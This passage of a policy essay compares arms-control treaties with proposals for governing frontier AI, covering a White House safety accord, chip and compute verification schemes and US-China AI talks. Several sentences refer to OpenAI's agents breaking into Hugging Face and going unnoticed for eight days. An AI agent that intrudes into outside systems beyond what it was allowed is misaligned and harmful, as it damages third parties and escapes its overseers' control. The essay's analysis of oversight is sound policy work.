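A defensible competitor clause would cover only the refusals and filters that a rival's release had made useless, and would not relax security or containment. An outside tester such as AISI would confirm that the rival's model was as capable, and the lower standard would expire after a few months unless the tester confirmed it again. Without these limits, the company that benefits from the lower standard would also decide whether its conditions were met.

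A conditional pause is harder to fix, because no company can meet the condition alone. Companies could jointly promise to pause and let inspectors check, but competition authorities may treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as a cartel. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, November 2026) offers developers advice on this risk. A law requiring the pause would avoid it.

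### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

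Officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December, as CNA (2026) reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

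These commitments concern what happens inside a company, which rules about public release don't cover. The control on unexpected access is aimed at the kind of failure that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. All signatories have the same deadlines, whatever their stated aims.

But a company can leave the accord without legal penalty, and each company hires its own auditor. The Chinese companies that publish some of the best open-weight models did not sign it, and it does not restrict intelligence agencies. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, calls self-regulation "tantamount today to no regulation" and asks for licences, independent testing and liability. That is too dismissive if the auditors get real access and publish what they find, but nobody could know whether they would when the companies agreed to the deadlines.

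The government could also abandon the accord as easily as the companies could. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider informal "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety tests and transparency.

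Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the industry, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. It can fine or expel them, and a federal agency must approve most of its rules. An AI body with the same powers could make the accord's promises binding on every American frontier developer, including any that had refused to sign.

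## What equal and unequal arms treaties have achieved

An American industry body would have no authority over Chinese developers or any country's armed forces. Only an agreement between governments could limit them, and governments have made both equal and unequal agreements about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

| Treaty | In force since | Members | Same rule for all? | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
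| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 191 | No, five members may keep nuclear weapons | In all the other members |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nearly 190 | Yes | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 | Yes | Routine visits, and surprise ones on request |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2021 | 75 | Yes | Members' existing nuclear inspections |

### Nuclear weapons for five states

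The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had tested one before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire any and admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003 (the count of 191 parties still includes it). Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the nine had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. The world had about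 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the fall came from the end of the Cold War and from separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

Inspection has had failures too. Until the 1990s the IAEA mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to those they had been visiting. The IAEA then wrote an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but members may decline to sign it.

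It is hard to tell how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented, because some members, such as Luxembourg, would not have built nuclear weapons anyway. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how willing each country was to commit to treaties in general, based on which other treaties it had joined, and used the estimates to compare members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

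This is better evidence than a count of members without bombs, but a general liking for treaties is a poor measure of how much a government wants a bomb. India, for example, has joined many treaties but refused this one. Few countries stayed outside the treaty for long and few ever started a weapons programme, so a handful of cases strongly affect the result. American pressure also explains some of the restraint. South Korea and Taiwan dropped weapons projects in the 1970s when the United States, which protected them, objected. Because every country in the study faced the same unequal treaty, the comparison cannot show how well an equal one would have worked.

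### India's objection

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh argued that the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made the arsenals of its five recognized nuclear powers permanently legitimate by extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. Western governments said that nuclear deterrence kept them safe, and he saw no reason why it should work for them and not for India, which had a nuclear-armed China on one border and Pakistan on another. He would accept either disarmament by all countries or an equal right to security for all of them.

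Singh was right that the 1967 cut-off is arbitrary as a test of who can be trusted. It favored the countries that got the bomb first. China tested its first in October 1964, less than two years before the Cultural Revolution threw its government into chaos, and would very likely have failed a test of political stability.

But equal treatment could mean fewer arsenals or more, and Singh used the argument to defend India's arsenal. Pakistan tested its own devices 17 days after India began its 1998 tests. Well over 180 countries have accepted the inferior status that India refused, and many share its grievance, so resentment alone doesn't explain which countries build a bomb. In 2008 the countries that control exports of nuclear equipment made an exception for India, agreeing to trade with it even though it kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

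### The 2026 review and the trouble with "equal" cuts

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet roughly every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Geo News reports that during four weeks of talks, drafters removed a statement that Iran had not complied with the treaty, all expressions of concern about North Korea, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

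The remaining text included a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites that were under inspection. The sentence would have added no new duty, because the treaty already forbids nuclear weapons to every member except the five nuclear-weapon states, but it named only Iran.

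The treaty stays in force without a final document, but the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The five have done little lately to keep their side of the bargain. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no talks on reductions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused to join the other two in making cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

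China has a point, because there is more than one way to treat countries equally when they start from different positions. The United States has about 5,200 warheads and China about 600. If each had to halve its arsenal, the United States would keep 2,600 and China 300. If each could have at most 1,000, the United States would have to dismantle 4,200, while China could build 400 more. Both rules treat the two countries equally, but each country would prefer a different one. Limits on AI chips or computation would raise the same difficulty between a country that leads and one that is catching up.

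### Poison gas

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all its members from keeping chemical weapons. Members declare what they have and destroy it in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who also visit ordinary chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. Russia had finished in 2017. These two countries had the largest stockpiles, and both destroyed everything they had declared, though they missed the final deadline of 2012.

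Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people and the United States had threatened air strikes. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. In April 2017 sarin killed at least 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. The OPCW later held the government responsible for chlorine attacks as well, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Syria denied all of this. OPCW inspectors had been warning for years of gaps in Syria's declarations. Members responded in 2021 by suspending Syria's voting rights.

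Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. Russia is suspected of keeping undeclared chemical weapons. Britain blames Russian military intelligence for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 with a nerve agent from a family that Russia had never declared. Russia denies the accusation.

The convention also has an exception that every state can use equally but nobody else can. It forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but permits it for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". A government may therefore use a gas on its own citizens that it may not use on enemy soldiers. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a drug related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held more than 800 hostages. The drug killed more than 120 of the hostages. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. Members did not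 decide until 2021, over Russia's objection, that spraying such drugs on people is never consistent with law enforcement.

### Germs without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful work cannot justify. This test of purpose is the same for every member. But the convention has no inspectors and only a few permanent staff in Geneva, while the OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, employs about 500 people.

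The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that look after its official texts. It set up Biopreparat, the secret programme that Alibek later described, around the time the treaty was being completed. Over the years, the whole Soviet effort employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not demand a visit, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

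Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. In fact, President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. Without inspections, a member that complied with the treaty could not prove it. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add laboratory visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose defence research and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

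### A ban that no holder has joined

In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone. It forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use them, or help any other state do so, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. This is the equal rule that Blix's commission and Singh both said they wanted.

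Seventy-five countries have ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, although 46 other countries came as observers (WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*). Members agreed on a programme to help people harmed by nuclear tests, and asked the nuclear states to keep the weapons under human control as AI enters their warning and command systems. A leading campaigner said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers, citing a British inquiry into test veterans and a French law widening compensation. Both measures concern the victims of past tests and do not reduce nuclear arsenals.

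Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier agreements did for poison gas. That may take decades, and the treaty came into force only in 2021. So far, every country it binds had either already given up nuclear weapons or never had any.

### Equality, inspection or military usefulness

Supporters of equal rules can point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its members and led to the destruction of the largest declared stockpiles. Supporters of selective rules can answer that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts five nuclear-armed states from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, has all five as members. No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which applies the same ban to every member.

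Military usefulness might explain both results better than equality does. By the 1990s the strongest armies had more reliable ways to kill than gas, which drifts with the wind and which trained soldiers can survive with masks and suits. They still believe that nuclear weapons protect them from invasion. Gas was more useful to Syria's government than to the US military because the government was losing ground to rebels sheltering in basements, where a heavy gas like chlorine sinks. However, the political scientist Richard Price has argued that a long moral taboo helped keep armies from preparing to use gas, so its low military value was partly a result of earlier bans.

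The case for inspection rests mainly on comparing the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Both apply equally to all members, and both ban weapons that are awkward to use in battle, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors, and the largest known secret programme grew up under the biological one. However, the biological treaty began in the middle of the Cold War, while the chemical treaty began after it had ended, when Russia was poor and much more open to foreigners. The Soviet Union might have refused to sign a biological treaty that required inspections.

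Four treaties are too few to show which of the three factors matters most, because the factors can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, and the treaties cover at most half of them. For example, no large treaty has let a few states keep a weapon that armies didn't much want. The treaties do suggest that equality alone will not persuade a government to give up a weapon it values, and that without inspection, members who obey a ban can't be sure that the others do.

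### Why states refuse to be inspected

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is a conflict between transparency and security. A state needs to see enough of its rival's military to be sure the rival is keeping an agreement, but what it sees may also help it win a war. A deal is possible only if each side can reveal enough to assure the other of its compliance without endangering its own security.

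Coe and Vaynman's examples include Iraq after the Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had destroyed most of his forbidden weapons by the end of 1991, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. Full openness would have shown Iran how weak he had become. He also suspected that American intelligence was using the inspections to learn about his security services, which American officials confirmed to reporters in 1999. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between openness and security in the great-power rivalries between the world wars and in the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races together account for nearly 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries.

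Inspected countries now also have reason to worry that declaring a site could help an enemy attack it. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let IAEA inspectors back into them since, as AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports. Even without proof that inspectors' reports guided the bombs, a government deciding whether to declare a site can see that declared sites are easy to find.

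An inspector checking that a data centre is not training a forbidden model might also learn where its power lines run, how its network is built and what its engineers have discovered. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to deter one another by threatening to sabotage data centres. That threat gives each rival a strong reason to keep inspectors out, so deterrence may make a later treaty harder to reach.

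### Technology that looks the same for both uses

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the conflict is worse for some technologies than others, depending on how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one and how widely the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. They point out that dual use alone cannot be what prevents agreement, because nearly everything is dual-use to some degree.

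A missile in a silo is easy to recognise and has little connection to civilian industry, so an inspector can count it without learning much else. When the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors need more visits and closer examination to tell them apart. When a technology is used in many industries and weapons, each closer look exposes more secrets. Verification is hardest when both are true, because the inspections needed to catch cheating are also the most dangerous for states to allow.

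Much of AI belongs in that group. The same chips can serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day. But engineers can sometimes make military uses of a technology easier to distinguish from civilian ones. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to about 3–5%, while weapons need about 90%, so inspectors can measure enrichment and fit cameras and seals to the equipment. Several proposals try to do something similar for AI.

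### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A treaty could require every chip to have a registered owner and location. China makes its own AI chips without ASML's best machines, so the count would need inspectors in Chinese factories too.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite pictures. Sixteen H100s, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, need only about as much electricity as twenty homes. A hundred secret clusters of that size could in principle complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a week, although linking them over long distances would slow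 the run considerably.

Inspectors can know that a data centre exists without knowing what it is training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the owner would keep a record of the training, including the data and the code. An inspector would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and have parts of the training repeated to see whether the results matched. If a forbidden run used 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The method works only for chips on the register, and both sides would have to trust the place where the training was repeated.

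Hardware could do more of the checking. Some American legislators want to require location verification, in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer unless he extracts the key or places it on another device near the server.

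*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, goes further and proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that both governments have examined. The second processor would block work that broke the agreed rules, such as training above a limit. A state could then prove that it was complying without showing anyone its models or data. This is attractive because it directly addresses Coe and Vaynman's conflict by greatly reducing what the inspector needs to see.

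Nobody mass-produces chips with such guarantees yet, and millions of ordinary ones will stay in use for years. The governments that owned the chips would also be the most able to break open the case. China already distrusts American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, partly because of American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Because of this distrust, a guarantee designed by one side would probably fail, so the two sides would first have to design one together.

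### What inspectors would miss

Nuclear inspectors rely on measuring how much uranium enters and leaves a plant. They calculate how much should remain and treat a shortfall as a warning. Someone who steals a model's weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

Small models are almost as difficult, since a legal cluster might train a specialised biological model in weeks. As training methods improved, a treaty that relied on counting chips would control less each year unless its members kept lowering the limits.

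How a model is used is the hardest thing to check. An army can run a permitted model on permitted computers to attack a power grid. A licence might require a developer to keep logs for an inspector, but an intelligence agency would not show its logs to a foreign rival. International inspection therefore has a reasonable chance of slowing the training of new, very large models, but it would do much less to control hacking tools and biological models that already exist.

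### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and kept turning the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That November the two countries did agree that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration let the talks lapse, then revived the idea in May 2026, after Mythos alarmed both governments.

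In September the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the U.S. statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what would count as an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

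On 10 November Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said he also expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful even between rivals, but it would not oblige either country to test anything.

President Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays a report from China's official news agency, which quoted Xi only as saying that the two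 countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's version does not rule out machines launching minor operations, and a person who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds would presumably count as "involved".

None of these steps includes inspections or penalties. War on the Rocks (2026) classed the September plans as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make accidental conflict less likely. It compared them with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. A hotline requires the same of both sides, whatever their aims, and reveals very little, which helps explain why two governments that distrust each other could accept it.

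The United States and China remain far apart on anything stronger. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips in other countries. Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, though the two presidents still expected to meet again in Miami in December.

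The incident channel also depends on what each government knows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face, the US government would have had nothing to report for the eight days OpenAI took to notice, while the Chinese government watched an attack come from American computers. American officials could then have used the channel to explain that it was an accident, but Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe them.
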